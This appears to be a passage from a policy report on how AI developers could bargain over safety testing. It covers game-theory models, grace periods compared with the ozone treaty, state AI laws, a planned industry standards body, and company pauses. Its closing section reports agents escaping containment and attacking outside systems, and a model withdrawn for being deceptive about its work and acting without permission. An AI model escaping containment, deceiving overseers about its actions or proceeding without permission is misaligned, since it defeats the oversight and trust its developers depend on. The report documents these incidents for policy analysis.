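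The result depends on who takes the customers. If A and B took the extra sales from each other, one company's loss would be the other's gain, and the deal with help would be worth 7 to the pair. But each company would then do better by breaking the deal, so they would need a way to enforce it. An agreement that would be worth a lot to two rivals can therefore become worthless if a third company outside the talks takes their customers. Karnofsky's argument against pausing alone rests on a similar worry.

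### What a weak tester will accept

With delay costing 1 a week again, B's response depends on how long its testing takes.

| Time B needs | Without a deal | What a deal would take |
|---|---|---|
| **Under 4 weeks** | B tests | Nothing |
| **4 to 8 weeks** | B refuses | A payment that A can afford |
| **Over 8 weeks** | B refuses | Faster testing, or a lighter duty that keeps the most valuable tests |

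The limit of 8 weeks counts only the benefits to the two companies. If a third developer also valued B's testing at 4 and helped to pay for it, the limit would rise to 12. The public also has a stake in the testing but takes no part in the talks. If B's testing were worth 20 to everyone else, society would gain from it even at 12 weeks, but the two companies would never arrange it themselves. Developers' failure to agree on a rule therefore doesn't show that the rule was bad.

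Extra time alone gives B only a weak reason to hire testers. Cutting its testing from 12 weeks to 3 raises B's payoff from 4 to 5 and A's from 1 to 5. If the new team reduced B's payoff by 2 per release, B wouldn't hire it, even though A and B together would gain a net 3. A standing offer of help weakens B's reason further, because B already gets 5 under that deal without hiring anyone. A deadline would probably have to come with a duty to hire and train testers, or with help that shrinks over time.

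A could get better terms if it convinced B that it would stop testing unless B signed. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) discusses Nash's 1953 treatment of such threats, in which each party improves its bargaining position by choosing what it will do if talks fail. If B believed the threat, both companies would expect 0 without a deal, and an equal split of the deal with help would give each 3.5. That is more than the 2 A got before, but less than the 4 B gets when there is no threat and no deal. But B has good reason to doubt the threat, because A would lose 1 by carrying it out, and the public would lose the benefit of A's tests.

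A company that commits unconditionally to testing gives up this threat, while one whose commitment depends on what competitors do keeps a version of it. For example, Anthropic's duty to match careful rivals can lapse if a single competitor is careless. Anthropic doesn't describe this condition as a bargaining move in its policy, but it could still give a careless rival a reason to improve if that rival wants Anthropic to be careful.

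### Being behind in capability

So far, the example has assumed that A's and B's models are equally dangerous. Suppose instead that B's model is far less capable, and testing it is worth only 1 to each company. Even with A's help, the tests would cost the two companies 6 in total and bring them only 2, so A has no reason to offer help. B can skip the tests without much harm, but it also gets no help building a testing team.

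As B catches up, its models become more dangerous, and it becomes worthwhile for A to make concessions in return for B's testing. This strengthens B's position. But A also loses more by delaying when its rival is close behind. If A then no longer tests without a deal, B loses the payoff of 4 it was getting from A's testing without giving anything in return, which weakens B's position. Catching up can therefore help or hurt B in the talks, depending on which effect is larger.

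*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain of this kind between two states. Each state can do research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes a failure that harms both. The first to reach transformative AI wins a large prize, and the other suffers a loss. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research and the leader shares some of its older discoveries, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either breaks the deal, they race from then on.

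When the prize is large, such a deal may work only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is moderate. A laggard that is very close would rather try to win, while a leader that is very far ahead sees little danger of losing and would rather keep its discoveries. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical cases, both sides accept the deal when the laggard is two discoveries behind. The laggard would race if it were only one behind, and the leader would stop sharing if the gap were three or more.

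A laggard may be most dangerous when it is fairly capable and strongly averse to losing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can use a technology now or wait until they understand it better. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits unless it catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard is closer to the leader, it uses the technology early, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. The paper also finds that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk, because states then deploy versions they would otherwise have thought too dangerous. Risk could rise in a similar way if A's testers gave B enough confidence to release a much more powerful model.

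*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes a case called "Subversion" that has the same pattern as the disagreement outcome in the example. The leading country pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. The laggard's refusal to pause comes from the capability gap, since both countries face the same choice between a full pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. With a testing shortfall, a company might refuse even if it had no hope of overtaking anyone.

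The leader's decision also depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead considers slowing down to the pace at which safety research advances. If the follower will also slow down once it catches up, the leader earns more by slowing down. If the follower will keep racing, the leader earns 0.3396 by slowing down and then racing, but 0.3448 by racing from the start (both per unit of its initial profit). This difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race. A promise from the follower to slow down could change the leader's choice if the leader believed it.

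*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) studies another kind of inequality, in which some developers compete against many more rivals than others. In the simulations, developers copy the most successful strategies. Arranging them on a regular grid made almost no difference to safety, but networks with a few highly connected developers had much less unsafe development. This suggests that persuading a few central companies may matter more than reaching everyone, though the simulations don't show what a company with too few testers would accept in bargaining.

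All these models leave out differences in how long the same test takes. They help explain capability gaps, and the worked example only shows how a testing shortfall might change the result.

### Exaggerated shortfalls

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. He found two convincing explanations. The first is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. The second is that they may be unable to commit credibly to a settlement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to states competing to build superintelligence and treats the second as more serious. Both problems can also prevent agreements between companies.

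A company knows far more than its rivals about how quickly it can test. Suppose that B needs 5 weeks and that the rule exempts any company that needs more than 8. If B is honest, it must test, and it gets 4 from its own testing and 4 from A's, minus 5 for the time spent, which leaves 3. If B claims to need 12 weeks, it is exempt and still gets 4 from A's testing. The lie leaves B better off by 1 and A worse off by 4. A company that can test in 3 weeks has no reason to lie, because it gains from testing anyway. The temptation is greatest for companies whose testing is somewhat too slow to be worth doing for their own benefit.

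A fast company might still lie to get help. If B can test in 3 weeks but claims to need 12, the deal with help brings it A's extra payment of 1, so it gets 6 instead of 5. A could remove this incentive by giving all of its help in kind. Suppose A spends 3 on staff and software that cut a slow company's testing to 3 weeks. A slow B then gets 5 and A gets 2, the same split as before. A fast B also gets 5 whether or not it lies, since it can already test that quickly, and lying would mean letting a rival's staff into its offices.

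A claimed shortfall is hard to check because outsiders can count a company's testers but can't easily judge how good they are at drawing out a model's abilities. A company can also create a real shortfall by moving staff to other work before the talks begin. Exemptions based on cost have a similar weakness. Anthropic's promise to make an effort to match a rival's better protection applies only if it could do so at similar or lower cost, and Anthropic is best placed to know what that cost would be.

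A laggard might exaggerate its capability to make its cooperation seem worth more, but this carries a different danger. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) cites earlier work in which a state that learns it is far behind gives up the race. It also cites work in which overestimating a rival can lead a state to invest too much in capability, which increases the risk. A laggard that bluffs could therefore provoke the leader into the race that the talks were meant to prevent.

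### Deals that stop paying

Fearon's second explanation, the commitment problem, arises when a party can see that the other will later have a reason to break the deal. Suppose A pays for everything at the start, 2 for help and 1 in cash. B then catches up in capability, and each week of delay now costs it 1.2. Its 4 weeks of testing cost 4.8 but are still worth only 4 to it, so it would rather skip them. If it did, A would be left with −2, which is 3 less than with no deal. If A expects this, it won't make the offer, even though both companies would gain if B could bind itself. A would then get 2 instead of 1, and B would get 4.2 instead of 4.

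A could pay in instalments, one for each release that B tests. It could also lend testers instead of training B's own staff, so that it can take them back if B stops testing. But this gives B reason to worry that if A pulled far ahead, A might lose interest in B's safety and withdraw its testers, leaving B with a duty it can't meet.

Stafford and Trager address the same problem in their model of states. A leader can't credibly promise to keep paying a laggard not to race, because it has no reason to continue once the laggard is too far behind to compete. Sharing technology solves this by keeping the laggard strong enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. The deal can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. Testing differs in that a company that loses its borrowed testers can go back to releasing models without the tests, but this is a threat only if the other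 company still cares about those models.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) estimates how long a pause between two countries could last before this problem ends it. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and if the follower refuses, the two countries race. In Gan's illustrative numbers, each country's payoff is 2.5 from a mutual pause and 1.0 from a race, so neither will accept monitoring that reduces its payoff by more than 1.5. At the start, enough monitoring to deter cheating reduces each country's payoff by about 0.86.

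The cost of monitoring a pause rises over time because computing power keeps growing, which lets a country that cheats catch up faster. A follower that secretly resumes work at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the paused leader, but one that resumes after two years needs only 5.74 months, so monitoring must detect cheating sooner. After month 18.9, the necessary monitoring costs more than the 1.5 that either country gains from the pause.

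Gan's model also includes a rough counterpart to a testing shortage, since the follower learns about safety at half the leader's full-speed rate. The agreement can last until month 25.5 if it includes verified safety research that matches the leader's. The country with the most to lose from paying for monitoring also limits how much monitoring the agreement can include. On Gan's formula, doubling the cost of monitoring for just one country would raise that country's cost to about 1.72 and rule out the deal from the start. The payoffs are assumptions, so the exact months mean little, but the result suggests that helping the weaker party can also benefit the stronger one.

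A deal that lasts longer can be harder to negotiate. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, because a party that cheats has more cooperation to lose, but also gives states more reason to hold out for better terms. In the worked example, B loses its gain of 1 if it refuses a deal for one release. If holding out won B an extra 0.5 on each later release, B would lose 0.5 overall under a deal covering two releases but gain 8.5 under one covering twenty. B would release its models untested while it held out. Short, renewable agreements would reduce the temptation to hold out, but they would also weaken the threat of losing future cooperation.

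### Rewards, penalties and shared profits

Han and colleagues extended their race model to let a safe developer influence its rival's speed. The developer can slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate, or speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action slows the developer that takes it.

Penalties worked well in part of the range where developers would otherwise race against their common interest. If a safe developer slows itself as much as it slows an unsafe rival, and the penalty is large enough to stop the rival, safe development prevails throughout that range as long as the final prize is large. But penalties could also reduce useful innovation where the risk was low. In several scenarios, rewards kept developers safe and sped up development without this side effect.

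All developers in that model find safety equally costly, so no penalty in it can fall on a company that is willing to test but slow. In the worked example, only a penalty of more than 8 would make B test for 12 weeks, and A and B together would be 4 worse off than without a deal. Such a penalty makes sense only if the public gains more than 4 from the tests. The model's rewards also go to a developer that is already safe, whereas A's help goes to a company that doesn't yet have the means to be. A company with little testing capacity may need help first and a reward for testing afterwards.

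Sharing profits narrows the gap between winning and losing the race. Bova and colleagues model a windfall clause under which the winner gives away part of its profits. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to worry about joining alone.

Firms can gain from giving money away because the clause makes the race safer. Suppose two firms are at maximum enmity, their capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they sign before they learn who is ahead. Without the clause, the formulas give an expected payoff of 0.17 per firm and a 67% chance of disaster. If the winner gives away half of its profits, and firms value those donations at 60% of money they keep, the expected payoff rises to 0.28 and the chance of disaster falls to 49%.

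Bova and colleagues also find that firms rarely want to withdraw after learning one another's capabilities. In the same case, a leader ahead by 0.2 expects 0.26 with the clause and 0.20 without it. Only a leader ahead by more than 0.8 would do better without the clause, and a gap that large occurs 4% of the time. The clause is also most attractive when the race is most dangerous.

These results depend on the assumptions that a disaster would ruin every firm equally and that the winner would keep its promise. The second assumption raises the commitment problem again, because Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with enormous profits might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise.

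A windfall clause doesn't speed up testing, but it could help a weak tester by making delay less expensive. If it cut the cost of a week's delay from 1 to 0.6, B's 12 weeks would cost 7.2, which is less than the 8 that its testing is worth to the pair. B would still refuse to test without payment, but A could now afford to pay it enough to agree. However, the saving would have to apply to ordinary releases, and the clause covers only an extreme windfall that may never come.

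### Evidence from experiments and companies

There is little direct evidence that AI companies bargain in this way. Fudenberg and Koh note that after Amodei called in September 2026 for developers to pace the frontier, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. Their public support doesn't show what any of the companies would accept, or what it would want in return. Companies' published frameworks are a little more informative, because they state some conditions under which a company would do more or less. But each company writes its framework alone, and none of those conditions is an offer that a rival can accept.

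The closest test with people is Fernández Domingos and Han's race game. Players tended to respond to their opponent's last move, which gives some support to the idea that a conditional promise could work. But they could not negotiate terms or pay their opponent to play safe. Both players also faced the same cost of safety, so neither had the equivalent of a testing shortfall.

Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game and extended it to races with up to five players. In each round, every model chose its move before seeing the others' choices. Adding competitors had no consistent effect across models. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a larger group of companies would reach a deal.

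Researchers have also simulated negotiations, though not between AI developers. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), language models play companies and public bodies that negotiate over rules. One run with a DeepSeek model reached its deadline with incompatible demands unresolved. A run with Google's Gemini in a different set-up ended in a compromise on turn 11 after a series of concessions. A researcher who used only one of these set-ups could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the parties could agree.

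A more useful experiment would give one player a higher cost of playing safe and let the players offer each other money, time or help. Some players could know their opponent's true cost, while others would have to rely on the opponent's word. Researchers could then see how often players exaggerate their costs and whether they keep a deal after the weaker player catches up.

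## Do later or lighter duties for less able developers work?

A common safety rule can accommodate a developer that tests slowly in three ways. A grace period temporarily excuses a developer from a duty that already binds others. A lighter duty requires less of a developer while it is small or behind. With lent or pooled testing, every developer has the same duty, but someone else does part of the testing. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that ended most use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined a grace period with help from richer members. American state laws on AI already set lighter duties for smaller companies.

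### The ozone treaty

Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person a year. The best known of these chemicals were CFCs, found in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996, with small exceptions. Developing countries had no limit until July 1999, when they had to hold their use at or below its average for 1995 to 1997. They then had to halve their use by 2005 and end it by 2010, 14 years after the rich countries.

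Extra time alone did not bring in China and India, the two largest developing countries. They joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and 1992, after its members agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries pay into this fund, which covers the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory needs $3 million of new equipment and the change saves it $1 million in running costs, the fund pays about $2 million. The fund also paid for closures, including $150 million for China and $82 million for India to shut down CFC production.

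Compliance has been very good. Every member of the United Nations joined the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Some developing countries missed deadlines, but most got back on schedule under plans they agreed with the other members.

The grace period still had drawbacks. Developing countries could lawfully increase their use of CFCs during it, and a country that used more between 1995 and 1997 got a higher limit afterwards. Smugglers also took CFCs into rich countries that had already banned them. The largest known breach came after the grace period had ended. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. They had detected the rise by sampling the air, without help from the factories. Later measurements showed that around half of the rise came from eastern China.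 Emissions then fell again.

### What an AI grace period would lack

The Montreal Protocol is weak evidence that grace periods work on their own, because it combined developing countries' ten extra years with a fund to help them comply and with trade rules. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty and later had to stop exporting to them, so a country that stayed out lost both customers and suppliers.

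An AI developer that refuses a common rule loses nothing comparable today. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal to change this. Countries such as India, Japan and Brazil would join EU members in requiring safety tests and independent audits for access to their markets. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would legislate duties for every frontier AI company operating there, including a duty to allow independent evaluation. But according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government has not yet given a start date or said which companies the duties would cover.

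AI also changes much faster than refrigeration. At Anthropic's 2026 release pace, even a one-year grace period could cover several generations of models.

The danger of a grace period depends on how long it is compared with the developer's lag behind the leaders. Suppose the leading developers reach a dangerous ability in month 0 and must test for it at once. A developer that is six months behind and has a 12-month grace period reaches the same ability in month 6 and can release untested models until month 12. A developer ten months behind could do so for only two months, and for one a year or more behind, the grace period would be over by the time it reached the ability. A grace period is therefore safest for a developer that is far behind and riskiest for one close to the frontier, whose cooperation the leaders want most.

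Each tonne of CFCs that a country used during its grace period did little damage, whereas a single AI model might do a great deal. If the developer has published the model's weights, the end of the grace period does not affect that model.

A safer grace period would end on a fixed date or when the developer's models reach a given ability, whichever came first. Someone would still have to measure that ability, but cheap public benchmarks might be enough to show that a developer is getting close, since they would not have to show whether its model was safe.

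The newest American agreement has no grace period. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies accepted identical deadlines in December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. By 31 December each must form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have had an independent board committee review its compliance.

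These companies differ widely in their testing, and the Future of Life Institute graded xAI far below Anthropic. They can probably all meet the same dates because the duties are light. A rich company can hire an auditor within a month, and the voluntary pledges set no deadline for finishing the audit. A duty to complete a full set of dangerous-capability tests by 31 January would have been much harder for xAI to meet than for Anthropic.

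### Where the laws draw the line

American states have mostly chosen lighter duties over later ones. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the two newest state laws. In the table, an operation is one arithmetic step during training.

| Rule | Which developers it covers | Start | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | January 2026 | All: a report with each new model, and incident reports within 15 days. Large companies: a safety framework as well. |
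| **New York, RAISE Act** | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | January 2027 | A safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | Large frontier developers | January 2027 | Annual independent audits, from 2028 |
| **EU, AI Act** | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | August 2025 | Risk assessment, protections and incident reports |

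In California, a company with $400 million in revenue that trains a very large model must still tell the public about the model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a framework for how it will test for catastrophic risks. Affiliated companies' revenue counts too, so a large company can't avoid the extra duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

Illinois gives every large developer, not only weaker ones, an extra year before its first audit. The delay still helps weaker companies more, because a company with good records could have passed an audit sooner. It also gives auditors time to recruit.

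The EU's rules apply according to a model's risk rather than its developer's income, so a small company with a model that poses systemic risk is covered. However, the EU's Code of Practice allows smaller firms simplified ways to comply, which may include exemptions from some reporting. A small firm that can't find qualified outside testers can ask the EU's AI Office for help. The Code also lets any developer do less for a model it can show is no riskier than one that has already been fully assessed. This should help a developer that trails its rivals, but the developer must know the other model well, and rivals seldom share that kind of detail.

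In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposes a standards body that would set benchmark thresholds and update them regularly. Any model scoring above them would count as frontier-class, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were public. Other models, "say from startups or academia", would be exempt.

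In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposes writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then overriding the states' own rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

### Small companies with dangerous models

The case for sparing small companies is that many compliance costs are fixed. If a full assessment takes 3,200 hours of expert work at $200 an hour, it costs $640,000. That is about 0.13% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 6.4% for one that earns $10 million. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers don't. Anthropic recommends in its policy that whoever decides which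 developers must provide risk analyses should try to spare smaller ones "unnecessary compliance burden". It adds that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, which would save a small team from starting again with each release.

The objection to a revenue threshold is that it measures what a company can afford, when the danger depends on what its model can do. A well-funded start-up can have a powerful model and almost no sales. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. Reaching California's computing threshold would take roughly 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, assuming each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A company could pay for that with investors' money and stay below the revenue threshold for years.

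Thresholds based on computing power can miss dangerous models too. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, much sooner than many people had expected. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some observers suspected that Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of those companies' models, a method called distillation. Nobody has shown this, but distillation lets a developer reach a given ability with less computing power of its own.

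Being behind is also a poor reason for weaker protections. If the leading companies put good filters on models with dangerous biological knowledge, and a trailing company offers the same knowledge without filters, the trailing company creates a new risk. A company outside the top three can have a model with this knowledge, as Meta found with Muse Spark.

Revenue seems a reasonable basis for deciding who must publish long documents and pay for annual audits, but it's a bad basis for deciding which models need testing. Hassabis's benchmark scores are better for that, although a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold or not try very hard on the tests.

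A lighter duty could also let a small company assume its model is dangerous instead of running an expensive test, and buy its filters and customer checks from another company. A company that publishes its model's weights would still need the test, because users can remove these protections.

### Sharing the work of testing

Pooling saves the most time when several developers would otherwise design the same test. Suppose a good biology test takes 2,000 hours to design and 300 hours to run on each model. Six developers would spend a total of 13,800 hours working separately, but 3,800 if they shared the design. Developers with few specialists gain the most, because designing the test takes the rarest skills.

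Each model still needs its own elicitation, and a weak team may do that badly even with an excellent test. If a shared test misses a danger in one company's model, it will probably miss the same danger in every other company's. Developers may also train their models to do well on a test they have all seen. Hassabis would replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter, and would eventually have the standards body write tests that it keeps secret from developers.

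Developers can share evidence as well as tests. The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI supports, plans to turn international standards into common assessment criteria. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, this should produce clearer evidence that others can reuse. A small company that builds on another developer's model might then rely on the original assessment for the parts it hasn't changed.

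Government institutes can do the testing themselves, but their capacity is also limited. The main American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and Kahn reports that CAISI is believed to have lost influence in struggles within the administration. American developers can voluntarily submit models for government review up to 30 days before release. But the government has not said which models are eligible or how the review works, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

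Limited capacity leads to queues. If five models arrive together at an institute that can test two at a time, and each test takes four weeks, the results for the last model come after 12 weeks. The institute has to decide the order, and a company's place in the queue could matter more to it than the difficulty of the test.

Elon Musk has suggested that rival developers test one another's models before release. He wants to include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). This would draw on the largest existing pool of skilled testers, and companies with weak testing teams, including Musk's own, would gain a lot. But a company that tests a rival's model learns about a competing product and profits if its release is delayed, so a neutral party would need to review the results.

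The ozone fund usually paid a factory only once, to change its equipment. AI testing has to be paid for again with every important new model, so a similar fund for AI would need a permanent income or would have to spend its money on training the weaker companies' own testers.

### The proposed standards body

The most ambitious plan for pooled testing came from Hassabis's essay of July 2026. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that supervises American brokers under a federal regulator. Developers would first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. This requirement would work somewhat like the ozone treaty's trade rules.

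The federal part of the plan stalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against it. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

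They provisionally call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to 李's summary of The Information's report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to supplement its work, but the group had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

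Stan (2026) adds in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers. These accounts all rely on unnamed sources cited by The Information. In early December SAFA still appeared to be a plan, with candidates for its top jobs but no confirmed members. The six companies in the White House agreement must hire auditors by 31 December, so they will probably choose them before SAFA can certify any.

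### Who pays and who gets in

Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power. Equal fees would take a larger share of smaller members' revenue. If ten developers split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $10 million, which is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 2% for one that earns $500 million. Fees proportional to revenue would avoid this, but the largest companies would then provide most of the budget and might expect more influence.

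FINRA's record gives some reason to worry about that influence. Kahn cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted". In the first year, FINRA applied the label to no firms, while SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought deserved it. SLCG isn't a neutral judge, because it advises securities lawyers, whose industry sues brokers, but it is still striking that FINRA labeled none.

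SAFA's membership is undecided. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in its first round of assessments, though they could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. This spares them the cost of testing for now, but it may also let the three founders write the tests before anyone else has a say.

The Straits Times reports that the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the leading companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American companies are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese models with public weights erode their commercial advantage.

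Leading developers could use common tests against rivals without writing an openly unfair rule. Hassabis wants developers to help fix critical weaknesses found after release. OpenAI can change a model that runs on its own servers, but a company that has published a model's weights can't change copies people have already downloaded. The rule sounds neutral but burdens open developers much more. It also reflects a real difference in risk, so the unequal burden doesn't prove that anyone intended to hurt a competitor.

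Some of the leaders' proposals would burden them heavily. Amodei wants a federal agency that could, from its first day, block the release of models, including Anthropic's. Hassabis would exempt most small companies' models entirely. But a company that can easily pass a test may welcome it, even if it loses some freedom, because the test burdens its rivals more.

Cohere doesn't seem to object to common duties as such. It was one of ten developers, including Mistral, Anthropic and OpenAI, that signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, agreeing to allow some independent testing of their models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta have not signed and that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the commitments. The wording is loose enough for a company with hardly any testers to accept. But six governments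 also backed the declaration, whereas Cohere objected to the standards body because Cohere's largest competitors were in charge of it.

Who votes on the tests may therefore matter as much as the tests themselves. Hassabis wants independent experts to hold a majority on the board, with seats for industry, government and open-source developers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The ozone fund went further by giving rich and developing countries seven seats each on its executive committee and requiring a majority of both groups for contested decisions. A similar rule would stop the leading AI companies from imposing a test designed to exclude everyone else, but it would also let the companies with the weakest testing block a test that their own models need.

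## Can developers slow down, alone or together?

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning does not exist yet, so each developer still decides for itself when to slow down. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice paused work on its most capable models and Anthropic postponed training its next one, although a common claim in the industry is that no company can slow down without losing its place to a rival. Leaders of both companies have proposed ways to slow down together, but an agreement between competitors to delay their products may break American competition law.

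### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a slowdown on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, using them to look for evidence that the larger run would be safe.

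OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the breach and preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, on 7 August the company stopped all Astra work that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and said this followed from the framework. So at least part of the slowdown came from a safety commitment that worked roughly as intended.

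OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure, and it did not tell reporters when the two-week pause had begun. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the pause would affect later releases but that he still expected a new model soon. By 12 September, OpenAI had released that model, GPT-6 Astra, to a limited group of users, while the largest training run was reportedly still on hold.

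Liu also reports that some people online suspect "paused for safety" could become an excuse for a training run that went badly. Outsiders have no good way to distinguish a safety pause from a failed run. OpenAI was under commercial pressure at the time. In the second quarter, its revenue had grown to $6.7 billion and its operating loss to $12.3 billion, while Anthropic's revenue was above $11.5 billion. That pressure gave OpenAI a motive to excuse slow progress, but it was an even stronger reason not to pause at all.

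The September pause followed another escape on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to use an offline copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* quotes the company as saying that it stopped the affected training run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. Work on weaker models could continue. Before restarting, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to test its systems further against attack.

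Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training restarted on 1 October without access to the live internet, so the wider pause lasted at most 11 days. OpenAI had good reason to check its systems, because the AI agents it sent to attack them found ways out of the virtual machines meant to contain the agents. OpenAI's only known losses are the model involved in the escape, which it abandoned, and what it called "a real competitive cost".

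The week after it announced the pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the company's head of safety systems, who said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with a task without asking permission. Altman described the decision as fairly normal, because the model would not have been good for users. A company doesn't need much concern for the public to withhold a product its customers would dislike. OpenAI also hopes to train later models from the same base.

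A slower process may matter more than any of these stoppages, which last a week or two, because it delays every model. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now requires a safety review before a model moves to each new stage, and that its new requirements slow releases.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* adds that the company had pushed back full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones. The announcement did not cover models already on sale.

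Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and was not a response to any actual or suspected incident. Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, though the count doesn't show how many were serious. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

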